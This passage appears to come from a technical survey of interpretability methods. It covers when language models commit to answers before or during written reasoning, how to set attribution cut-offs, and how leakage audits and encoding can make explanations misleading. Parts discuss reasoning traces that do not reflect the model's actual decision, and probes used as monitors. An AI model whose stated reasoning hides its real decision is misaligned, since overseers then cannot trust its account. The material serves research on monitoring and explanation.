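AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. It was almost perfect on anachronisms, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the answers in every model. The models leaned strongly toward an answer before writing anything, but they could still change it. If an evaluator places the cut-off at the end of the prompt and the model is then misled by its own text, the explanation will omit the features that carry the misleading step.

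To test whether the probe direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote. As a baseline, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to it. The probe direction flipped more answers than the random ones for every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the larger models. The random directions also flipped many answers, levelling off at around half, as we would expect if they had pushed the model into guessing.

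Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on the choice of whether to call a software tool, using two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for every pairing of model and benchmark. Steering flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the pairing. Baseline steering with a true-or-false direction from an unrelated task flipped no choices.

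In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it cannot play songs. Under steering, it writes in its reasoning that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and then does so. An attribution from this tool call would probably identify that sentence as a cause, although the steering had already pushed the model towards a call before it wrote the sentence.

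Neither experiment proves that the models had decided before writing, because both teams kept steering while the model generated text. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from steering the answer token directly. When they tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe still worked well on anachronisms, but steering flipped hardly more answers than the baseline did. In the tool experiments, between 5% and 10% of the way through the reasoning, the probe's accuracy dropped and then recovered. Its first and last readings agreed in just over 80% of cases, so the model's lean had changed in up to a fifth of them.

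### From a lean to a commitment

A stricter definition separates the two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compute the model's preference at every token before the answer appears:

δ = log-probability of continuing with a "yes" answer − log-probability of continuing with a "no" answer

The commitment time is the first token at which the preferred answer matches the eventual one, |δ| is at least 2 (about 88% confidence), and the preference never flips afterwards. On simple arithmetic questions with a fixed answer format, Qwen3-4B committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before its answer became visible. The answer appeared after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The measure follows the model's own answer, right or wrong, which is what someone explaining a decision needs. However, it can only be computed once the response is complete, and it depends on which words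 count as "yes" and "no".

Zhang and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of stopping the model partway, letting it continue, and treating the same final answer as proof that it had already committed to that answer. If the software always picks the most likely token, the continuation just reproduces the original text, so the test would place the commitment at the first token of every response.

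Stopping the reasoning early and asking the model to answer immediately avoids this problem. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence of reasoning for three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They define the "commitment boundary" as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model often commits at something close to a single moment. The boundary's position varied by model. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

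To check the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same share after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The text after the boundary therefore has much less influence on the answer, but it still has some. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards confirming the boundary, because the runs with altered early numbers did not include the later text, where the model might have caught the error.

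Scalena and colleagues selected different cases from Cox and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, which removes many of the cases where the answer is likely to be present from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) covered both kinds of problem with two much larger models. On easy recall questions, the answer could be read from the activations long before the text revealed it, while on hard science questions the models' reasoning looked genuine.

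Other decisions form very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that can act or abstain, and probed for the decision at four points in the reasoning. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three quarters, no better than a classifier given only the text, and 0.976 at the end. Models can also drop early answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only if its forced answer stays correct from then on. By that standard, models committed near the end of their reasoning, even where they could often answer correctly straight from the prompt. In some solutions, GPT-OSS-20B made confident guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped them.

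A probe can also date a decision wrongly because it detects the model's next word instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict that candidate was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%), while a probe trained to predict the model's final answer was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%). The final answer was unreadable 16 tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion, but could be read with 86% accuracy one token before.

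The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues could not determine why, because the model, the task and the type of probe all differed. An evaluator who uses a probe to set the cut-off should therefore train a second probe at the same positions to predict the upcoming word.

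### Locating the decision in the layers

When the answer is a single word, the whole decision may take place within one pass through the layers. Patching can then show where it happens. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". Each sentence had a twin of the same length with "so" in place of "yet". They ran the model on one sentence, replaced the activation at one layer and position with the twin's, and computed:

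effect = (L with the patch − L without it) ÷ (L for the twin − L without the patch)

L is the difference between the logits of the two answers. An effect of 0 means the patch left L unchanged, and 1 means it moved L to the twin's value.

The effect of patching depended on the token position. At the word "so" or "yet", patches in the early and middle layers changed the answer, but patches in later layers did not. At the last token of the prompt, patching the whole vector had little effect in the lower layers and began to flip the answer around layer 15 of 32. Patching only what attention had added at the last token changed the answer in some of the middle layers but not in later ones, which suggests that later layers bring in little new information about the choice.

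The layer 15 result shows that, by that layer, the last token's vector contains enough information to determine the answer. Patching the whole vector after the final layer must transfer the answer, because the logits depend on nothing else, so the experiment is informative only about how early the patch starts to work. Even at layer 15, the vector may contain the evidence but not yet the decision. In the toy model, replacing A and B together changes Y just as surely as replacing D. The model might combine the evidence slightly later, or it might have combined much of it earlier, at the word "yet", when it had already processed most of the relevant text. Bhattacharyya and Wein think that both positions contribute, with early layers making a decision mid-sentence and middle layers finalizing it at the last token.

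The shift between positions also appears in other models. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), patching was effective at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the final token in late ones. A cut-off therefore needs a token position as well as a layer. A rule such as "everything below layer 15" would admit features on the word "yet" from layers where they no longer affect the answer.

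The depth at which the decision is made also differs between models and tasks. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) swapped last-token vectors in models that process images and text, and the swap became fully effective at about 60% of the network's depth. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability of the answer rises through the middle layers and often jumps near the end. Removing the answer's direction changed whether the model was correct in up to 55% of cases for one model and task. The paper found no depth that holds for every task. Evaluators have to locate the decision again for each new model and type of question.

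### Features for words the model has not written yet

Excluding every feature whose label mentions the outcome is unreliable, because a model can plan a word in advance, and the features for that word can then influence the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is", and they fed features that promote "an".

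When Hanna and Ameisen switched such planning features off, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", amplifying the features fivefold raised the probability of "an". Most of this effect disappeared when they froze the model's other features, so the planning features seem to work largely through the features for "an". The "accountant" feature is a cause if the stated outcome is "an", but if the outcome is "accountant", it is part of the decision or restates it, even though its label and activation are the same in both cases.

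A probe can sometimes predict a later word from a model's activations even when the model has not planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many tokens ahead although the model plans nothing. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. By that standard, planning was rare over longer distances. The Qwen3 models carried rhyme features from the first line of a couplet to the second, but mostly did not build the second line around the rhyme.

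The location of a plan also varies between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched activations between couplets in several model families. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, compared with 7% at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly stored the rhyme at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had its "rabbit" features. An evaluator who copied the cut-off from the Claude study would therefore look for the plan in the wrong place in most of these models.

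### What a wrong cut-off costs

We can see the drawbacks by adding times to the toy model. Suppose B is active from the prompt onwards, A becomes active at token 20 of the reasoning, the model decides at token 30, and R and S become active immediately afterwards. The table ranks the eligible variables, excluding the decision D, by their total effect on Y.

| Cut-off | Eligible | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
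| Token 10 (too early) | B | B 1.0 |
| Token 29 | A, B | A 2.2, B 1.0 |
| Token 40 (too late) | A, B, R, S | R 3.0, A 2.2, B 1.0, S 0 |

With the right cut-off, the ratio of the scores is close to the true ratio of 2 to 1. It differs slightly because the scores measure the effect on the output, not on the decision, and A also affects the output through a path that bypasses D.

The late cut-off produces the more deceptive error because R accounts for 3.0 of the output's 3.2, which makes the explanation look almost complete. The early cut-off leaves most of the output unexplained, so an evaluator who checks the total will notice that something is missing. This is a reason to choose the earlier of two plausible cut-offs when the aim is to find reasons. But a cut-off at the prompt may be too early, at least for reasoning models on hard problems, because the steps that settle the answer may be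 in the text the model writes.

If a decision forms gradually, no single cut-off is correct. The evaluator can compute the ranking twice, once with the cut-off at the last point where another answer still scored higher and once with it at the point where the final answer's lead became stable. A feature that ranks high both times is a good candidate for a cause. One that appears only in the second ranking may be a cause that acted late or a restatement of the decision, and needs further checks. Leakage audits in machine learning start from a similar rule, which admits only information available at the time of the prediction.

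## Screening for restatements with a leakage audit

The same problem occurs in ordinary tables of data, where the restating feature is a column. Machine learning researchers call it target leakage, where the target is the outcome that a model has to predict. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) gives a version based on time, in which a column leaks if nobody could legitimately have it yet when the model makes its prediction. The cut-off rule is the same test with "decision" in place of "prediction".

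In a medical example often cited in this literature, a model scored very well at predicting which patients would develop high blood pressure within the next year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) objected in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that the model's inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors mostly prescribe these drugs after diagnosing the condition, so the column restates the diagnosis, much as "say Austin" restates the choice of Austin.

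Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite this case in a survey that found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They sort leakage into eight types, most of which are faults in how researchers choose the test data or keep it separate from the training data. Illegitimate features are a single type, which they do not divide further because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. Instead, they ask researchers to state which features suit the task and justify the choice.

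Screening for restatements is harder with a language model. A doctor knows that a prescription follows a diagnosis, but nobody has comparable knowledge of most SAE features, so an auditor has to rely on measurements instead.

### What audits of tables have found

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaking columns contribute to reported accuracy. They used a US health survey with 442,067 respondents, 5.7% of whom had been told they had had a heart attack. Before fitting any model, they sorted the 39 inputs into tiers by risk of leakage. They then trained ten kinds of model, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks, on each tier.

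| Inputs | AUROC, range over ten models | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8905–0.8933 | 0.412–0.429 |
| Without coronary diagnosis and chest scan | 0.8395–0.8440 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Also without prior stroke | 0.8309–0.8362 | 0.233–0.243 |
| Only 15 items that people can report themselves | 0.8178–0.8225 | 0.210–0.219 |

Removing two columns, one recording an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and the other a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for probes) by about 0.05. Scores based on the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive when the outcome is rare, fell by well over a third. Because all ten models lost about the same amount, the extra accuracy must have come from the columns rather than from any particular way of modelling them.

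Bin Tareaf and colleagues call the two columns "post-diagnostic", but the drop in accuracy shows only how much information the columns carried about the outcome, not whether the diagnoses came after it. Coronary heart disease causes heart attacks, so some respondents presumably had that diagnosis first, and for them the column records a risk factor.

In a second audit, the leak was certain because the researchers knew how the label had been computed. In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) re-examined the first release of their water-quality dataset. A rule with fixed thresholds had set the quality label from eight columns, all of which were also model inputs. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of those columns. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored about 0.996, where 1 is perfect.

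Neji and colleagues then applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. It assigned 99.7% of the importance to four of the label-defining columns and their copies. All 28 inputs were label-defining columns or copies of them, so the total for leaking inputs had to be 100%, and the result doesn't show that SHAP detected the leak. SHAP could only show how the importance was split among these inputs. For instance, temperature and its copies received 50.1%, and the four columns for chlorine and cloudiness together received 0.3%.

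When Neji and colleagues changed how they computed SHAP, a rescaled copy of temperature moved up the ranking. When they used only the real measurements, the copy ranked first and the original temperature column ranked third. The total for temperature and its copies hardly changed between the two SHAP methods, at 50.1% and 51.8%.

Leaks can also be too noisy to stand out. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, presents a software package that audits medical models, and tests it on gene activity in 2,015 samples from ovarian cancer patients. The task was to predict three-year survival. Korkmaz planted three leaking columns, one of which was a copy of the outcome with a lot of random noise added. Together they raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.810. The package scores each column on its own:

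score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

A score of 0 means the column alone predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The audit flags a column at 0.9, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. It flagged none of the three planted columns. The noisy copy scored 0.540, an AUC of 0.77, and the other two scored 0.205 and 0.157.

A joint test did give a lower p-value with the planted columns (0.0099) than in a clean analysis (0.2673). The test summarises all the columns by their main directions of variation and checks whether these predict the outcome. The planted columns may not explain the whole difference, because the clean analysis also divided the data differently. Korkmaz did not run the joint test on an analysis that differed only in the planted columns.

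### A screen for features inside a model

These audits suggest five checks for the features at the top of an attribution list. Before starting, the auditor needs a cut-off and should also fix the thresholds and tiers, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. The checks come from work on tables of patient data and sensor readings, so their error rates may be quite different inside a language model.

It makes sense to screen only the top few dozen features, because an SAE can have millions. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that as the number of features grows, illegitimate features become more likely and checking each feature becomes harder.

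#### Date each feature

The auditor records the layer and token position at which each feature was active and compares them with the cut-off. If the cut-off is right, a feature that was active only after it cannot have caused the decision.

Researchers can date information much more precisely inside a model than in most tables, because every activation has an exact layer and position. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay from the diagnostic codes for that same stay. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, and one of the codes used to predict death in hospital is the code for brain death. The widely used MIMIC databases contain no log of when each code changed, so a researcher can't recover what was known on a given day.

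It is easy to lose this advantage by summarising too early. Analysts often describe a feature by its highest activation anywhere in a response. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' results from their activity on a course website, gives the rule to follow instead:

summary at time t = f(records up to time t)

An analyst has to remove the data after the cut-off before computing a summary. If the analyst computes a student's average over the whole term and then deletes the later records, the average still includes them. Similarly, suppose a feature for the wording of refusals is inactive until the model has written "I cannot", and then reaches a strength of 8. Its maximum is 8 over the whole response but 0 over the tokens before the cut-off.

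A feature that appears too late to cause the decision may still represent information the model used to make it. The residual stream carries information forward through the layers, so an SAE trained on layer 20 may have a "Texas" feature even if the model worked out the state in layer 8. The layer 20 feature is then a copy of a representation that was early enough to affect the decision. The auditor should therefore look for a counterpart in earlier layers before ruling out "Texas" as a reason. A feature from before the cut-off can also be a restatement, because the model may have been leaning towards its answer well before then, and the feature may record that lean.

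#### Measure how well each feature predicts the outcome alone

The auditor runs the model on a few hundred prompts with varying outcomes, records each feature's activation at the position where it received its attribution, and computes the feature's AUC for predicting the outcome. A restating feature should score far above most others.

In the toy model, let the outcome be whether Y is above zero, as if Y were the difference between the logits of two tokens. The scores are then:

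| | A (evidence) | B (evidence) | R (output feature) | S (by-product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC alone | 0.943 | 0.688 | 0.9995 | 0.995 |
| Rescaled score, alarm at 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The alarm flags only the two restating features, but the margin is small because A is very close to the threshold. This result also depends on S being an accurate copy. If the noise in S had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, S would also score 0.89, and the check could not separate the by-product from the main cause.

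Noise alone can therefore hide a restatement. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 and 1 with normally distributed noise added, the score drops below 0.9 when the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.43. This fits Korkmaz's findings, in which the package flagged a copy with noise of 0.3 in all 50 simulated datasets but missed a copy with noise of 1.0 in the cancer data.

A relative threshold would have worked better there, because the noisy copy scored more than three times as high as the best gene in the clean analysis (0.167). Comparing each feature with the others is probably better than relying on a fixed threshold, although it would not have helped with the other two planted columns, which scored about as high as the best genes.

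If the test set contains only harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, a feature for harmful content will predict refusal perfectly, and so will any feature that restates the refusal. The auditor can distinguish the two only on prompts where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the test set should include as many of these as possible. A feature may also score well just because the prompt's wording predicts the outcome, so the auditor should compare it with a classifier given only the prompt text.

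#### Compare the decoder direction with the output tokens

A feature writes its decoder direction to the running sum, and comparing that direction with the readout directions ranks tokens by how strongly the feature promotes them. If the chosen token is near the top, the feature is probably an output feature. For a behaviour such as refusal, which has no single token, the auditor can look for the words that usually open a refusal. The bottom of the list is also worth checking, in case the feature is one of those that suppress the likely token.

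This check is based on what a feature writes, so it complements the previous one. In the toy model, it finds R but misses S, because S affects nothing. It would still find R if R were noisy, as long as R kept its large weight in the output.

The audit's false alarms include early features that recognise words in models such as Gemma-2. Features for planned words, such as "accountant" in Qwen3, are a more serious problem because they promote one word of the response and help to cause another. The auditor therefore has to compare each feature's direction with the token being explained, not with the whole response.

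#### Remove suspects in tiers and recompute

In this check, removing a feature means taking it off the list of candidates while leaving the model unchanged. The auditor removes features in tiers. The first tier might contain features dated after the cut-off, the second features that promote the chosen token, and the third features that predict the outcome suspiciously well. After removing each tier, the auditor ranks the remaining features again and fits a new probe to see how well they predict the outcome.

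In the toy model, a probe given all four variables predicts the outcome perfectly. Without R and S, its AUC is still 0.998, because A and B together contain nearly everything that went into the decision. If the SAE had missed B, removing R and S would have lowered the AUC to 0.943. A large drop therefore suggests that the list is missing some of the reasons. It could also mean that the tier contained a real cause, as may have happened with coronary heart disease in the survey.

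If accuracy barely drops after the auditor removes a tier of features, the remaining features may contain the reasons for the decision, as the auditor hopes, or just more restatements of it. When Neji and colleagues removed the 20 altered copies from the water data, the score fell only from 0.996 to 0.987, because the eight original columns still determined the label. The dates of the remaining features are the best guide to whether they are reasons or restatements.

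The type of probe also matters. On the water data, logistic regression scored only 0.80 because a linear model cannot represent a rule made of thresholds. A linear probe may also miss a restatement that switches on when one feature is above a certain level and another is below a certain level, so a nonlinear probe is worth fitting too.

#### Test groups of features together

Features that look harmless individually can together form a restatement. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes such a case. A port, a berth or a mooring date alone does little to predict how long a ship will stay, but the three together nearly identify the individual visit. When researchers split the records at random, 97% of test cases had a combination that also appeared in the training data, so a model could in effect look up the answer.

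In a language model, an SAE may spread one concept over several near-duplicate features, each with a moderate score. The auditor can group features that tend to be active together, add up their attributions and compute one AUC for each group. Neji and colleagues found that group totals stayed stable while the order of the copies changed, which supports using the totals. A group that predicts the outcome much better than its best member needs a closer look.

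Joint tests are prone to false alarms, though. In Korkmaz's simulations without real signal, the joint test flagged 74% of the datasets with a leak and 6% of the clean ones. When the data contained real signal, it flagged every condition, including the clean one. A language model's features always carry real signal about what it will do, so a significant result for the whole list is very weak evidence of a leak. In the toy model, the two causes, A and B, have AUCs of 0.943 and 0.688 separately and 0.998 together, so as a pair they look like an almost perfect restatement.

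Testing small groups of features with similar dates is more useful, because a positive result narrows the search to a handful of features, whereas Korkmaz's joint test does not identify any column.

### Decisive causes look like restatements

The main objection to this screen is that a feature that really does settle the decision will also predict it almost perfectly, so the screen can flag a genuine cause. This happens in the toy model if we halve the weight of B, so that D = A + 0.25B. A becomes an even more dominant cause, and its score rises from 0.89 to 0.96, which is high enough to be flagged. Likewise, if a model refuses every request about nerve agents and little else, a "nerve agent" feature will predict refusal as well as any restatement could.

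*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) tries to draw this distinction in medicine by separating three kinds of input. Leaking inputs should not be available at all. Defining inputs are the measurements from which doctors derive the diagnosis under an agreed definition. Powerful inputs only correlate strongly with the diagnosis. The paper's test relies on the fact that a defining input, unlike a powerful one, makes the others redundant. Once the model has a defining input, even powerful inputs stop contributing.

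The same test works on the toy model. A linear probe fitted to A and B gives them weights of 2.2 and 1.0. Adding R reduces A's weight to 0.2 and B's to zero, but adding A to a probe that already has B leaves B's weight at 1.0. The test therefore flags R as a restatement but not A, even in the version where A sets off the alarm.

The test would give the wrong result on the Dallas prompt. A probe that has the "Texas" feature gains little from also having "Dallas", because "Texas" already contains what matters about Dallas for the answer. "Texas" would therefore fail the test for making its own cause redundant, although it comes before the decision and is one of the best explanations for it. The test detects that one feature summarises others, and a summary can come before or after the decision.

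The screen can therefore flag features that may restate the decision, but it cannot prove that they do. Only the date check can rule out a feature as a cause, and it is only as reliable as the cut-off. An auditor who deletes every flagged feature may delete the main reason for the decision, and the new ranking will seem free of restatements because the remaining features are all weaker. It is safer to publish the ranking with and without each tier, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did with their accuracy scores, and to mark which features failed which checks. Features that predict very well and date from before the cut-off are most worth testing by intervention.

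### Where the analogy breaks

In an ordinary prediction task, leakage eventually becomes apparent. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives the example of radiologists who label scans as healthy or diseased and also note the size and location of any abnormality. A model trained with these notes scores well in testing but is useless in practice, because nobody has written such notes for a new scan. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, one of the most common recommendations for detecting leakage in engineering is to deploy the model on a small scale and see whether it still works.

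A small deployment would not expose a restating feature. The model computes "say Austin" each time it is about to answer "Austin", so the feature is as available on new prompts as it was on old ones. A probe that reads it will stay accurate, but this accuracy doesn't show whether the feature is a reason for the answer. The exception is a monitor that has to raise an alarm before the model decides. A feature that appears only after the decision is missing when the monitor has to make its prediction, so the analogy to leakage holds in that case.

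Leakage in a table inflates an accuracy score, so the drop after removing a column is a fair measure of the harm it did. But a restating feature can badly distort an explanation while adding almost nothing to a probe's accuracy. In the toy model, removing both restating features lowered the AUC by only 0.002, even though one of them had ranked first by effect on Y.

Finally, an output feature is a working part of the model, unlike a leaked column, which doesn't belong there. Medical models whose inputs help to define the disease are a closer parallel. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI models for kidney disease, found that many studies predict the disease from laboratory values that help to define it. According to the review, such models are acceptable for automated classification but are not evidence of early prediction. *Machine learning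 for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a study from Tanzania, had the same problem because its inputs included blood pressure, which helps to define those disorders. The researchers kept the measurements and narrowed their claim from predicting future disease to sorting patients by present risk.

An overseer can likewise keep the "say Austin" feature and narrow the claim to how the model produced the word. All of this takes the features and their scores as given, but the method that produced them may have had access to the answer.

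## When the explanation method has seen the answer

The answer can get into an explanation in two ways. First, the explanation can include a restating feature such as "say Austin", whose activation carries the answer. A leakage audit checks for such features. Second, the explainer, the procedure that chooses which features to show, may already have the answer. Its choice can then reveal the answer even when the chosen features are unrelated to it.

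*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) illustrates this with a patient who has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. The explainer has the patient's full record but highlights only one item, which is height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither is relevant to pneumonia, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict the diagnosis as accurately as from the full record by seeing which item is highlighted, without knowing its value.

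Puli and colleagues call this encoding. Auditing features one at a time would miss it, because height alone predicts the diagnosis no better than chance. Most research on encoding concerns explanations made of inputs, such as pixels, words or test results, but the argument also applies to features inside a model.

### How a selector learns a code

Encoding first drew attention in methods that train two networks together. A selector takes in the whole input and picks a few features. A predictor receives only those features, with a placeholder for the rest, and predicts the class. Training maximises roughly this quantity:

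log-probability that the predictor gives the correct class − λ × (number of features shown)

The number λ sets the penalty for showing more features. The penalty is supposed to push the selector towards the most informative features, but Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that it doesn't always do so. When the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the two networks do best by showing at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and signals the class by which feature it shows. For handwritten digits, one pixel could stand for "3" and another for "8", whatever their brightness. The selector can also signal one of the classes by showing no feature.

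L2X, a published method of this type, behaved much like this in practice. When Jethani and colleagues limited it to one pixel per image, it classified digits with 96% accuracy. They also extended the argument to cases where the class is uncertain, in which different combinations of features can represent different probabilities.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

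| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector hides five of the eight values, yet a reader who knows the code gets every label right. Oosterhuis and colleagues say that a selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection:

P(label | values shown) = P(label | values shown, and this selector chose them)

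The first row fails this test. If we know only that the first feature is 1, the label is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If we also know that this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, the label is certainly 2. Puli and colleagues arrived at nearly the same condition in the same year.

Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector leaks nothing about the label or the hidden features if and only if the probability of its selection depends only on the values it reveals. They built a selector that meets this condition by revealing features in steps. It bases each choice only on what it has already revealed, and it can't hide a feature again after revealing it.

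### Causes that the code makes redundant

Encoding can also remove a real cause from the explanation. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. A heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. If a selector shows the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second, its choice reveals the troponin result. It can therefore leave troponin out without losing accuracy, and a reader would conclude that troponin did not matter.

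Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) measured how often this happens in *Hide&Seek*. In their synthetic data, the sign of one variable, the switch, determines which other variables affect the outcome. They proved that a jointly trained pair can omit such a switch at least as often as its more common sign occurs, which is half the time in this data. Two jointly trained methods, INVASE and L2X, identified the switch in about 51% and 58% of cases. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding by training the predictor separately, identified it every time.

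Ellinson and colleagues' own method also had a median of 100%, although it trains both networks together. It replaces hidden features with random draws from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor cannot easily detect which features are hidden. In theory the draws should depend on the values shown, but this is difficult, so the researchers drew each feature independently. The method still found the switch more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. Even so, its explanations were not accurate in general. On real credit-card records with synthetic labels, 28% to 39% of the features it selected in the tests with a switch were irrelevant.

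Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed can omit the same kind of cause.

### Attribution for a chosen class

Most popular attribution methods do not train a selector. They score features for whichever class the analyst names, and the analyst usually names the class that occurred. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores for an input x change with the class c:

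e(x, c) ≠ e(x, c′) for some pair of classes c and c′

A class-independent method computes a single set of scores, e(x), from the input alone. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) are all class-dependent.

Jethani and colleagues proved that if a class-dependent method uses the true label y, its top features can appear to predict that label better than all the features together:

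average of log P(y | top features for y) > average of log P(y | all features)

A class-independent method cannot do this. Leaving out features cannot improve an ideal prediction on average, so the gain must come from using the label to choose which features to keep. The method gives low scores to features that count against the label, so they drop off the list. In one of the paper's examples, a patient whose notes include "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

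The researchers tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When given the true label, many of the methods scored better with a subset of features than with all of them. Some of this improvement could come from error in the scoring model, which may handle small subsets better. But two methods that cannot leak on average exceeded the full-feature score by much less, so leakage is probably the main reason.

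An analyst can use the model's predicted class ŷ instead. The prediction depends only on the input, so the scores can no longer leak the true label on average. They can still make the predicted class look too likely for a particular input:

P(ŷ | top features for ŷ) > P(ŷ | all features)

We can see this in the toy model when the evidence conflicts, with A at 1, B at −1 and Y at 1.2. If Y is the first token's logit minus the second's, the first token has a probability of 77%. Attribution for that token gives A a score of 2.2 and B a score of −1.0, so a list of the evidence in its favour contains only A. A reader who sees A and assumes that B is at its average of zero would expect Y to be 2.2 and the probability to be 90%.

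Jethani and colleagues propose "distribution-aware" methods, which favour features that reproduce the model's probabilities for all classes. In the toy model, such a method would favour showing B, because the probabilities are wrong without it. The practical gain was modest: when the other methods used the predicted class, a distribution-aware method had the best score on two of the three datasets, but one of those leads was well within the margin of error. On the third dataset, the discharge notes, LIME and a version of SHAP did slightly better.

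Another approach is to choose the features before the model makes its prediction. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) does this for images and reports that its masks often include regions that ordinary attribution leaves out. The classifier receives only what the mask lets through, so the reader knows what information it had. But choosing first does not by itself rule out encoding, because L2X also picks its pixel before its predictor names the digit.

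### Evaluator models, and how encodings pass them

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues proposed detecting encoding by scoring explanations with a separate model, EVAL-X. They remove features at random from its training inputs, so which features are missing is unrelated to the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from the values that remain. If an explainer highlights the height of every pneumonia patient, EVAL-X must predict from height alone and should do no better than chance.

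Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that simple encodings can pass this test. They used film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy. Their first encoding takes only the predicted label from the classifier and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. They counted an encoding as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% lower than the classifier's.

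| Words highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

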